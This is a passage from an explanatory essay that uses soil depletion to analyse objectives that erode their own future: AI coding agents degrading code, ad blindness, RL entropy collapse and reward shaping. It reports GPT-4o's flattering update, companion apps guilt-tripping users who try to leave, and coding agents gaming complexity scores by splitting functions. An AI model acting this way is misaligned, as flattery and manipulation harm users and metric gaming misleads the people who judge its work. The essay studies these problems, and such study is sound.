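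Both experiments suggest that an agent's later work depends more on whether its earlier code works correctly than on how tidy it is. Erosion may be a little like organic carbon on Broadbalk, which researchers could measure and which affected the wheat somewhat, but less than chalk and potassium did.

### Evidence from working projects

Real projects are larger and last longer than these experiments, and people have to read the code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent and code complexity by 41 per cent, and both remained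 elevated.

He and his colleagues also estimated how each project's code affected the pace of later work, and concluded that the extra warnings and complexity slowed it. This is the closest match in software to an objective that erodes its own future.

The Cursor study is weaker evidence about cause than the paired experiments because the projects chose when to adopt the tool. A team that adopted it at the start of a period of intense work would show a similar burst of activity followed by a similar lull, even if the tool did no harm. Matching projects on their previous six months of activity reduces this problem but cannot rule it out. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, so the results come from much older models than today's.

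### Can agents restore the code?

Refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does, could do for software what lime did for the acid soil at Qiyang, if agents did it well. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 short programs, once on its own judgement and once with a tool that located problems and scored the code from 1 to 10. A refactoring succeeded if the program still passed its tests and its score went up. The tool raised the success rate by 21 to 26 percentage points, but the agent used three to five times as much text and was working towards the same score used to judge success.

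On the worst code, with starting scores below 4.9 for C++ and 7.1 for Python, agents with the tool did worse than agents without it, because the deeper changes it prompted more often broke the program. Hagatulah and colleagues used one fairly small model, and stronger models might cope better with badly degraded code. If the pattern holds, though, refactoring early takes less work than repairing the code later, much as adding a little lime each year would have been easier than rescuing a dead plot.

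*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes tests in which Codex and Claude Code, two widely used agents, repeatedly refactored the same code. Most of the improvement came in the first pass. Later passes kept adding code and making its parts more dependent on one another.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models write less unnecessary code, but their functions are often just as oversized. The figures below come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page in November 2026. "Effort" is how much reasoning the model was set to do.

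| Model | Effort | Checkpoints passed (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The best score, 16.3 per cent, is only three checkpoints above GPT 5.5's. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote less verbose code than the average human project, but every model in the table had more erosion than the human average of 0.34. Both models that appear twice had less erosion with more reasoning.

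These are averages over all stages, so a lower figure could reflect either cleaner initial code or slower deterioration. A model could halve its average erosion by writing a cleaner first version, even if its code then deteriorated as fast as before. Snorkel AI would need to publish each model's erosion at each stage to distinguish the two.

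## What do training signals based on immediate results use up?

Training signals based on immediate results can use up users' willingness to give their attention, as well as the variety in a model's behaviour that it needs to keep learning. The clearest evidence about users comes from advertising. Flattery by chatbots is a weaker parallel, because it can harm users while improving the numbers companies measure.

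### How Google measured ad blindness

Internet companies usually decide whether to make a change by running an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version for a week or two while others keep the old one. A test of extra advertisements in search results is likely to show more revenue, because more advertisements attract more clicks. But the test may end before users learn to ignore the advertisements, a habit that Google's researchers called "ads blindness".

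Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that simply running the test for longer does not solve the problem. The immediate effect of extra advertisements varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine, which can hide the slower change in users' habits. Fisher had a similar problem with the weather on Broadbalk, and the Google team, like him, solved it by comparing groups under the same conditions.

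For months, one group of users saw the extra advertisements every day. Each day, the researchers also showed these advertisements to a new group drawn from people who normally saw the usual number. Both groups saw the same version of the page that day, so any difference in their click rates had to come from what they had seen before. After a trial ended, the researchers could also show the long-term group and its control group identical pages and check whether they still behaved differently.

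Across ten changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 5 per cent at once, but after *t* days users click less by

8% × (1 − e<sup>−*t*/60</sup>)

A two-week test would show an average gain of about 4 per cent. The gain would disappear by day 54, and revenue would eventually settle 3.4 per cent below its original level. A manager judged on the first 90 days would still show a gain of about 1 per cent.

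Users' willingness to click could also rise. It depended on the quality of the advertisements they had already seen or clicked, according to *Focus on the Long-Term*, the research paper on the project (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015). Relevant advertisements that led to good pages made users more willing to click, somewhat as manure built up soil carbon at Rothamsted.

In 2011, Google changed the auction that selects search ads to account for these long-term effects. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and the business.

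If the objective is revenue during a two-week test, all four conditions for a self-eroding objective hold. Revenue depends on people's attention, extra advertisements reduce that attention, the attention changes over months, and the test gives no value to the attention left at the end. But Google cared about revenue well beyond two weeks. Once its staff had measured the loss, showing fewer advertisements was in the company's interest.

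### How often short tests mislead

Google's result is not typical of A/B tests. In a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, most participants thought that a change rarely has opposite effects in the short and long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the discussion, cites a Netflix review of 200 tests. In 95 per cent of them, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months.

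The participants named three exceptions: changes to content quality, games that push players too hard to spend money, and some pricing experiments. The table gives examples of the first.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking, including one against clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
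| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining searches | Users came back less often |

The Netflix comparison could not have detected a reversal that took two years, like the first one in the table. Companies also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so long-running tests are not a fair sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and one year.

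A measure that predicts long-term use may also stop predicting it once a company starts to optimise the measure. One participant gave the example of a platform that finds that users active after seven days are often still active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it can raise the number of users active at seven days without affecting the number active at 60.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

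In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. The updated model praised poor ideas, validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery and released the model.

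In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Neither account reports that people used ChatGPT less, although this sounds like a self-eroding objective. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, according to four employees, people who tried the flattering version in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily. The loudest complaints came after the full release.

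In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and which some users found cold. By October, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. None of this proves that flattery increases use over several years, but it gives little reason to think that the company would have corrected the problem because of its usage figures.

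The harm to some users was much clearer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. A company can cause harm like this without undermining its own objective, just as a farmer's fertiliser can pollute a neighbour's well without reducing the farmer's yield.

Companies can also favour flattery without training a model on usage figures. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, a forum post, compares choosing between updates to a step of reinforcement learning. If a company keeps the updates that bring users back and discards the others, its models may gradually become better at bringing users back, whatever reward the engineers used in training.

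### Do users tire of an engaging chatbot?

Flattery seems to build trust over a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

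In a longer experiment, enjoyment faded faster than the wish to continue. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned about 2,000 British adults to chat with a model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how much it behaved like someone seeking a relationship.

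At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. The month of use had no detectable benefit for mental or social health.

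Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like this behaviour later. A company that measured enjoyment would therefore see a decline, but one that measured return visits might not.

A tactic that prolongs use may also drive people away. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what popular companion apps did when a simulated user said goodbye. In 37 per cent of cases the app tried to stop the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with people, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase.

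The team then showed 1,137 people a brief exchange with an invented app. Manipulative replies made them more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it, especially if the replies were needy or coercive. But they were only stating intentions about an app they had never used. The tactic that prolonged conversations the most, hinting that the user would miss out on something, rarely provoked hostile responses, so it may also be one of the safest for the company.

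Companies can look for kinds of engagement that correlate with long-term use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that, at Pinterest, saving items and exploring related ones predicted retention better than browsing large amounts of content quickly. But the data were observational. People with more free time may both save more and return more often, so encouraging others to save items might not bring them back. Sigerson and colleagues report that, at Pandora, estimates from observational data sometimes had the wrong sign.

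The second condition is doubtful for chatbots. Companies depend on users' trust, and losing it could have lasting effects, but it is unclear whether optimising for immediate approval lowers trust enough to reduce later use.

### Why a model needs variety

Reinforcement learning can also use up something inside the model. A language model writes in small units called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy, *H*, measures how widely it spreads these probabilities:

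*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent, the entropy is 0.06. Researchers average the entropy over many tokens to measure how varied a model's writing is.

Engineers typically train a model on mathematics by having it attempt each problem several times and checking the answers automatically. The training program then makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely. If every attempt gets the same mark, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

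A model that solves a problem half the time will almost always produce both right and wrong answers in eight independent attempts. A model that solves it 1 per cent of the time will do so in only about 8 per cent of sets of eight. The weaker model has more to learn, but it rarely produces a correct answer to learn from.

### Trading entropy for reward

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 openly available models with three training methods and found that, without intervention, entropy fell sharply early in training. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73 per cent of their entropy and achieved 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance.

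The test score, *R*, closely followed the equation

*R* = −*a*e<sup>*H*</sup> + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and set of training problems. As *H* falls, *R* rises. When *H* reaches zero, e<sup>*H*</sup> is 1, so the score cannot go above *b* − *a*. The table shows this for invented values of *a* = 10 and *b* = 60.

| Entropy | Score | Gain from the last 0.2 of entropy |
|---|---|---|
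| 0.6 | 41.8 | |
| 0.4 | 45.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 47.8 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 2.2 |

Each further loss of entropy brings a smaller gain, and at 50 there is no entropy left. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 steps of training and could predict scores over the next 200 steps with an error of about 1 per cent.

Entropy falls because training usually strengthens choices the model already favours. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the more likely one does well. If training raises its probability to 80 per cent, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.50. But if a token with a probability of 10 per cent does well and rises to 30 per cent, entropy increases from 0.33 to 0.61. Cui and colleagues found that the first kind of change was more important for most of training.

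They therefore limited the updates applied to the small share of tokens that contributed most to the loss. One method, Clip-Cov, leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and another, KL-Cov, penalises large changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to using the methods with an open-source training library, gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Training method | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 32 billion parameters |
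|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

By the time entropy had levelled off under standard training, KL-Cov was keeping it more than ten times higher. These models also scored higher, which supports the claim that variety helps later learning. But under the equation, with *a* and *b* fixed, a model with more entropy should score lower. The equation therefore seems to describe training without entropy control, rather than a tradeoff that applies to every model.

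### Gains without the loss

Later experiments support this narrower reading. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, kept a model's entropy near its starting level by adding a bonus for variety whenever entropy fell too low. The model's accuracy on a hard mathematics test kept rising and overtook that of the same model trained without the bonus. Cui and colleagues had found an ordinary entropy bonus ineffective, so adjusting the size of the bonus during training may matter.

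Entropy also predicted performance poorly. If the equation held generally, lower entropy would go with higher scores on every test. Jin and colleagues found a strong correlation of this kind on a coding test (−0.89), but the correlations on six other tests ranged from −0.15 to +0.63.

Theoretical work supports the mechanism but not a fixed exchange between entropy and performance. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives how a small update to the model changes entropy. It finds that entropy collapses by default once better-than-average attempts dominate training, but that changes in entropy are not directly tied to performance. Losing entropy can still matter, because *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a mathematical result showing that when entropy is low, later updates can only be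 small.

Some of the loss of entropy comes from the training method rather than the pursuit of reward. Common methods limit how much one round of training can change a token's probability, often to about 20 per cent of its current value. A token at 1 per cent can then rise only to about 1.2 per cent, while one at 60 per cent can rise to 72 per cent. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28 per cent, entropy no longer collapsed.

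More entropy is not always better, because a model that chooses almost at random cannot learn much either. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) found that performance was best at an intermediate level of entropy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that raising the upper limit prevented collapse but the model still stopped improving later, so running out of variety is only one reason why training stalls.

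### Learning or depletion?

Some of the fall in a model's entropy during training is simply learning, because a model that has learned the right answer should stop giving wrong ones. Training depletes something useful only when the model also loses approaches that could have solved other problems.

Jin and colleagues found signs of this. They updated the model one, two or four times from each batch of attempts. More updates per batch raised the reward in training and, under the usual limits, made entropy fall faster. Average accuracy on new mathematics problems improved by less than 1 per cent, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell. Models whose entropy had collapsed further also tended to be more overconfident, giving high probabilities to wrong answers as well as right ones.

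Entropy therefore partly meets the first condition, since later learning needs some variety. The second condition holds under standard training but is avoidable. The fourth also holds under standard training, because each update is optimized for reward on the current attempts, without regard to what the model could learn afterwards. A larger γ would not change this, because γ weights later rewards within an attempt, not the results of later training.

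The third condition, slow recovery, is the weakest part of the comparison with soil. Engineers can save a copy of the model before training and return to it if variety collapses, but a farmer has no saved copy of lost topsoil. Engineers who return to the copy lose what the model has learned since then and the money spent on computing, but they recover all the variety the model had when they saved it.

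## Can an objective be made to count what it leaves behind?

An objective can count what it leaves behind if it adds the value of the remaining stock to each period's reward. With the right value, an objective that covers a single season leads to the same choices as a long-term one. The right value is hard to find because it depends on the discount factor, how much of the stock is left and the condition of other stocks.

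### Seeing a stock and valuing it

Telling a system how much of a stock remains does not give it a reason to preserve that stock. Suppose a crop needs 150 kg of nitrogen per hectare and the soil can supply 60 kg. A tenant in the last year of a lease who has no soil test might apply 120 kg to be safe, which leaves 30 kg in the ground. A tenant with a test would apply 90 kg and leave nothing. The test saves the tenant money but leaves the soil more depleted, because the tenant's objective does not include next year's soil.

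Conversely, an agent can maintain a stock it cannot observe if its reward depends on the stock and it has indirect information about it, such as the crop history in the CyclesGym rotation test. But if the reward includes an explicit value for the stock, whoever calculates the reward has to measure the stock.

### Deriving the price

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, splits a long-run objective into the present and everything after it. Let *V*(*s*) be the largest discounted total that anyone can earn starting from state *s*. Then

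*V*(*s*) = max over actions of [this period's reward + γ*V*(*s*′)]

where *s*′ is the state that the action leaves behind. A one-season objective omits the second term. A designer who can estimate *V* can put the term back by adding γ*V*(*s*′) to the season's reward.

For a small change in a stock *S*, only the slope of *V* matters. Using one more unit now leaves one unit less for next year, which costs γ*V*′(*S*) at a steady stock. This is the shadow price, λ (lambda). An extra unit next year would raise that year's profit by π<sub>S</sub> and become 1 + *F*′(*S*) units for the year after, so

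λ = γ[π<sub>S</sub> + (1 + *F*′(*S*))λ]

Solving for λ gives

λ = π<sub>S</sub>/(δ − *F*′(*S*))

If the owner uses the stock until the profit from one more unit, π<sub>h</sub>, equals λ, this becomes the earlier rule for how much of a stock to keep. For soil carbon, *F*′ is −*k*, so the price is π<sub>S</sub>/(δ + *k*).

Suppose that depleting a stock brings in 100 now but loses 10 a year from next year onwards. At a discount rate of δ, the future loss is worth 10/δ today, which is 190 when the discount factor γ is 0.95 and 90 when it is 0.90.

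| Objective | Gain now | Cost counted | Net | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One season, no charge | 100 | 0 | 100 | Deplete |
| One season, with a charge of 190 | 100 | 190 | −90 | Keep |
| All future years, γ = 0.95 | 100 | 190 | −90 | Keep |
| One season, with a charge of 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 | Deplete |
| All future years, γ = 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 10 | Deplete |

The one-season objective behaves like the patient one when the charge is 190, but still favours depletion when the charge is 90. The charge therefore protects the stock only if the person who sets it is patient enough.

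### Why reward shaping cannot replace patience

Engineers often add bonuses to a reward so that a program learns faster, a practice called reward shaping. In the potential-based version, they give every state a number Φ (phi), its potential, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward at each step. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this does not change which behaviour is best, according to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. Over *T* steps, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so everything cancels except

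γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. The second term depends only on where the program started, so it is the same for every plan.

This guarantee stops a program from collecting bonuses by repeatedly returning to the same states, but it also means that shaping cannot correct a discount factor that is too low. In the example, a patient owner values the intact stock at 200 at the start of a year, counting that year's 10. An engineer might use 200 as the potential of the intact stock and zero as that of the depleted one, with the program's γ at 0.90. If the program depletes the stock, shaping adds 0.9 × 0 − 200 = −200 to its reward once. If it keeps the stock, shaping adds 0.9 × 200 − 200 = −20 every year, which also comes to a discounted total of −200. Because shaping lowers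 both totals equally, the program still gains 10 by depleting the stock.

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) describes a method that does make a short-horizon program act as if its horizon were longer. At each step, it adds part of the next state's estimated value to the reward without subtracting the current state's. If the designers want a discount factor of γ but train with a lower one, γ′, the bonus is (γ − γ′) times the next state's estimated value. In the example this is 0.05 × 200, or 10 a year while the stock remains intact. At a γ′ of 0.90, these bonuses are worth 100 today, which raises the total the program counts from 90 to the full 190.

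Reducing γ′ while adding the bonus also avoids counting the same loss twice. A program with γ at 0.95 already counts the loss of 190, so a further penalty of 190 would stop it from depleting the stock even for a gain of 300.

The team tested the method on five simulated robot tasks and found that it generally sped up learning, though only slightly on one task. Learning was slower with potential-based shaping than with the original reward.

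The result depends on the estimated values. In a small demonstration, an agent moved along a row of ten positions, and the best plan required accepting an early loss. An agent trained with half the intended γ acted short-sightedly. Adding values estimated from the results of random moves led it to the best plan. Adding values estimated from the short-sighted agent's own results did not help. Random moves earned even less than that agent from the starting position, but the values estimated from them ranked the positions in a more useful order. Similarly, a designer who estimated the value of soil from the accounts of farmers who were running it down might set that value too low, because good soil is worth less to someone who is about to exhaust it.

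### Paying for the final stock

When a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the first term of the shaping total does not vanish. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), training runs of limited length can end in states with different potentials, which can change the best behaviour. The usual solution is to set the final potential to zero. That is right if the designers want the original objective, but an objective that stops too early needs a value on the final stock.

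Suppose the stock in the example belongs to a landlord, and a tenant with γ = 0.95 has five years left. Depleting the stock in the first year gains the tenant 100 and costs 10 in each of the other four years, a loss worth only 35 today. If the landlord promises to pay 200 for an intact stock at the end, the tenant who depletes it also loses a payment worth 155 today, which brings the total loss back to 190. The payment also deters depletion in the final year, when the tenant would gain 100 but lose a payment worth 190.

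Farmers and lawyers have long put a value on what a departing tenant leaves in the soil. Lawes, who founded Broadbalk, published *On the valuation of unexhausted manures* in 1875. In England and Wales, *The Agriculture (Calculation of Value for Compensation) (Amendment) Regulations 1980* include a table of the value left in cattle and sheep manure, per tonne of feed, after one and two growing seasons. The incoming farmer benefits from the remaining nutrients, so the outgoing tenant receives compensation.

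A price set by law can become outdated. *A Review of Tenant Right Valuation*, from the CAAV, a British association of agricultural valuers, reports that the statutory values for what tenants left behind had not changed for many years, although its actual value had risen greatly. Tenants under those rules would have had too little reason to leave the land in good condition.

### Burt's model of two soil stocks

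Soil is harder to price than the stock in the example because several of its properties matter at once. *A Farm Level Study in the Economics of Soil Conservation* (Burt, 1978) models wheat farms in the Palouse, the hilly region that Taylor and Young later studied. The windblown soil there is mostly over 100 feet (30 metres) deep, but erosion could remove the topsoil, which averaged about 18 inches (46 cm), and the organic matter, which made up about 3.3 per cent of the top 6 inches. The model's two stocks are topsoil depth and organic matter. Each year the farmer chooses how much of the land to sow with wheat, up to 87.5 per cent, to maximise discounted income over an unlimited future.

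The yield of wheat, in bushels per acre, is

*a* + 35.1(1 − 0.9<sup>*x*</sup>)(1 − 0.6<sup>*y*</sup>)

where *a* is the yield on subsoil, *x* the depth of topsoil in inches and *y* the percentage of organic matter. Because the two brackets are multiplied together, the value of each stock depends on the other. If organic matter falls from 3.3 to 2.3 per cent, the yield drops by 3.7 bushels where topsoil is 18 inches deep but by only 2.0 bushels where it is 6 inches deep. An inch of topsoil is worth about half a bushel on an 18-inch layer and 1.5 bushels on a 7-inch one.

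With wheat at $4.20 a bushel and a discount rate of 6 per cent, it paid to grow as much wheat as possible on almost all the land. Organic matter would settle at about 3.5 per cent, slightly above the average at the time, but the land would lose an inch of topsoil every 28 or 29 years. Someone who counted only organic matter would conclude that the soil was improving. After roughly 330 years the topsoil would be down to 6 inches, and by Burt's equation the yield would have fallen by about 11 bushels an acre (0.7 tonnes per hectare).

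The farmer in Burt's model takes the loss of topsoil into account and depletes it anyway, because losses spread over centuries count for little when discounted at 6 per cent a year. The plan hardly changed at discount rates between 4 and 8 per cent. In the abstract of *Farm level economics of soil conservation in the Palouse Area* (1981), Burt similarly concludes that intensive wheat growing pays best in both the short and long run unless wheat prices are low.

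Many upper slopes already had 6 inches of topsoil or less. There, ploughing mixes in subsoil as the surface washes away, so the topsoil stays the same depth but its organic matter is diluted. Burt modelled this land with organic matter as the only stock. These are the results for wheat at $3.10 a bushel, in 1978 dollars.

| Organic matter (%) | Best share of land in wheat (%) | Value of one more percentage point ($ per acre) |
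|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 60 |
| 3.0 | 57 | 45 |
| 6.0 | 73 | 16 |

The last column is the shadow price, which roughly matches the formula above. Under the best plan, organic matter settles at about 2.9 per cent. Burt's equations imply that an extra percentage point at that level would earn about $3.40 an acre a year and shrink by about 1.4 per cent a year. Dividing $3.40 by 0.06 + 0.014 gives $46, compared with about $47 in Burt's results.

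The model leaves out plant nutrients and soil chemistry because Burt expected depth and organic matter to reflect much of their effect. That assumption would have failed at Qiyang, where acidity ruined the crops. Burt also noted that if roots could not penetrate a layer within about three feet of the surface, the model would need a third stock, the depth of soil above that layer.

Coxhead also points out that farmers in the model can affect the soil only by changing how much wheat they grow, so higher wheat prices always increase erosion. In later models farmers can also invest in improving the soil, and higher prices may then encourage them to conserve it.

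### Whose discount rate?

Setting a price on soil requires a judgement about how much the future matters. Berazneva (2014), in *Agricultural productivity and soil carbon dynamics*, modelled maize farms in western Kenya, where farmers choose how much fertiliser to buy and how much crop residue to leave on the field rather than use for fodder or fuel. The table shows the best long-run plan at three discount rates.

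| Discount rate | Value of soil carbon ($ per tonne) | Carbon kept (tonnes per hectare) | Residue left on the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 148 | 40 | 100% |
| 10% | 120 | 36 | 86% |
| 15% | 108 | 20 | 41% |

A later version, *Agricultural Productivity and Soil Carbon Dynamics* (Berazneva, Conrad and colleagues, 2019), found that farmers' behaviour implied discount rates from 5 to 25 per cent. Actual farms had smaller carbon stocks than the model's optimum, which the paper attributes partly to impatience and partly to poor information and imperfect markets. An adviser who used a rate of 5 per cent would tell many of these farmers to keep more carbon in their soil than they would want to, even if they understood the soil perfectly.

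### Rewards for keeping options open

A designer who does not know what an AI system will have to do next cannot calculate what each part of its surroundings will be worth. One approach is to reward the system for remaining able to do many different things. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the agent gets an extra reward that depends on how quickly it could reach each of a range of possible goals from its current state. If it breaks a vase, it loses part of this reward because it can no longer complete any task that needs the vase.

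An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. This fails when the task requires an irreversible change, because the agent loses the whole reward whatever else it does and has no reason to avoid further damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, where the agent would lose the same reward for breaking the eggs as for setting fire to the kitchen.

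They compared the methods in small grid worlds. In one, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. In the others, the agent can reach its goal sooner by breaking a vase or pushing boxes where it cannot retrieve them. The table shows the average number of unwanted actions per run.

| Extra reward | Taking the sushi | Breaking the vase | Trapping one box | Trapping two boxes |
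|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to do future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The basic future-task reward led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the person would otherwise eat it and make future tasks involving sushi impossible. The researchers solved this by counting only the tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing.

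These tests are tiny, and the exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the reward reduced the damage on that puzzle from 3 boxes per run to about 1. The researchers set the size of the extra reward by trial and error, choosing the largest that still let the agent finish its current task. They did not calculate how much of the present task the future options were worth, so the extra reward is not a shadow price.

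Attainable utility preservation, a related method from Turner and colleagues (2020), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, whereas Krakovna and colleagues compare the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. They argue that this difference matters when damage is delayed. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Attainable utility preservation can penalise the agent for opening the door, if it predicts the damage. But once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues' comparison gives the agent a reason to close it, because the vase would have stayed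 intact if the agent had done nothing since the start.

If designers know roughly what future tasks will be, they can estimate more directly how hard each state would make those tasks. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) tested a simulated robot on sequences of ten tasks in 32 arrangements of blocks. In one example, a robot that planned only for its current task cleared a block out of its way by putting it in the blue area, then had to move it again because the next task needed that space. A robot that also considered the expected effort of later tasks made a slightly longer first move to put the block where it wouldn't get in the way.

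### Wrong prices and missing stocks

A rough estimate of the charge for depletion is often good enough. In the example where depletion brings in 100 and the real loss is 190, any charge above 100 protects the stock, so an estimate that was 40 per cent too low, at 114, would still work. But a charge that is too high can prevent worthwhile uses. A charge of 300 would prevent a use worth 250, which is more than the real loss.

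A fixed price is likely to cause large errors when the stock changes. On Burt's thin soil, a percentage point of organic matter is worth $16 an acre when the soil contains 6 per cent. If the level fell to 3 per cent, using that price throughout would give a loss of $48 an acre, but adding up Burt's values as the level falls gives about $86.

The payments farmers need also vary between places. *Farmer Adoption and Payment Design Under Risk* (Malik, 2026) modelled American farmers who receive a yearly payment for each ton of soil carbon above a baseline. Persuading them to adopt practices such as no-till took $8 a ton on well-drained soils and $32 on poorly drained ones. A uniform payment of $20 would therefore be more than enough on well-drained soils and too little on poorly drained ones. Farmers also needed higher payments when it was less certain how much carbon the soil would store.

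An objective that counts some stocks but not others can shift damage to the ones it leaves out. A farmer who had to pay for lost carbon but not for acidity might apply more ammonium fertiliser, which adds carbon by increasing crop residue but also acidifies the soil.

A single total can hide the loss of one stock when another grows. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of empowerment, a measure of how many different states an agent can reliably bring about. An agent that saved the sushi but broke a vase might have as many options as before, so a penalty for lost empowerment would miss the broken vase. Adding up soil stocks at fixed prices carries the same risk, because a gain in organic matter could appear to make up for the loss of topsoil that the crop needs more.

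An agent may also learn to raise the measure without preserving the stock. If a scheme paid once for each ton of carbon added to the soil and charged nothing for losses, a farmer could build up carbon, collect the money, release the carbon by ploughing and start again. Malik's yearly payment avoids this because it falls when the carbon does. Potential-based shaping prevents the same cycle by subtracting the value of the state the agent is leaving.

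Neither safeguard helps if an agent can easily manipulate the measurement, as coding agents did when they improved their complexity scores largely by splitting functions.

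## Would a fixed limit protect the resource better?

Rothamsted staff plan to start applying phosphorus to Broadbalk again when the amount in the soil falls to a set level. They have not put a price on that phosphorus, and a fixed limit like this avoids the need to work out what each unit of a stock is worth. But someone still has to choose the level, measure the stock and make sure people or programs keep to the limit.
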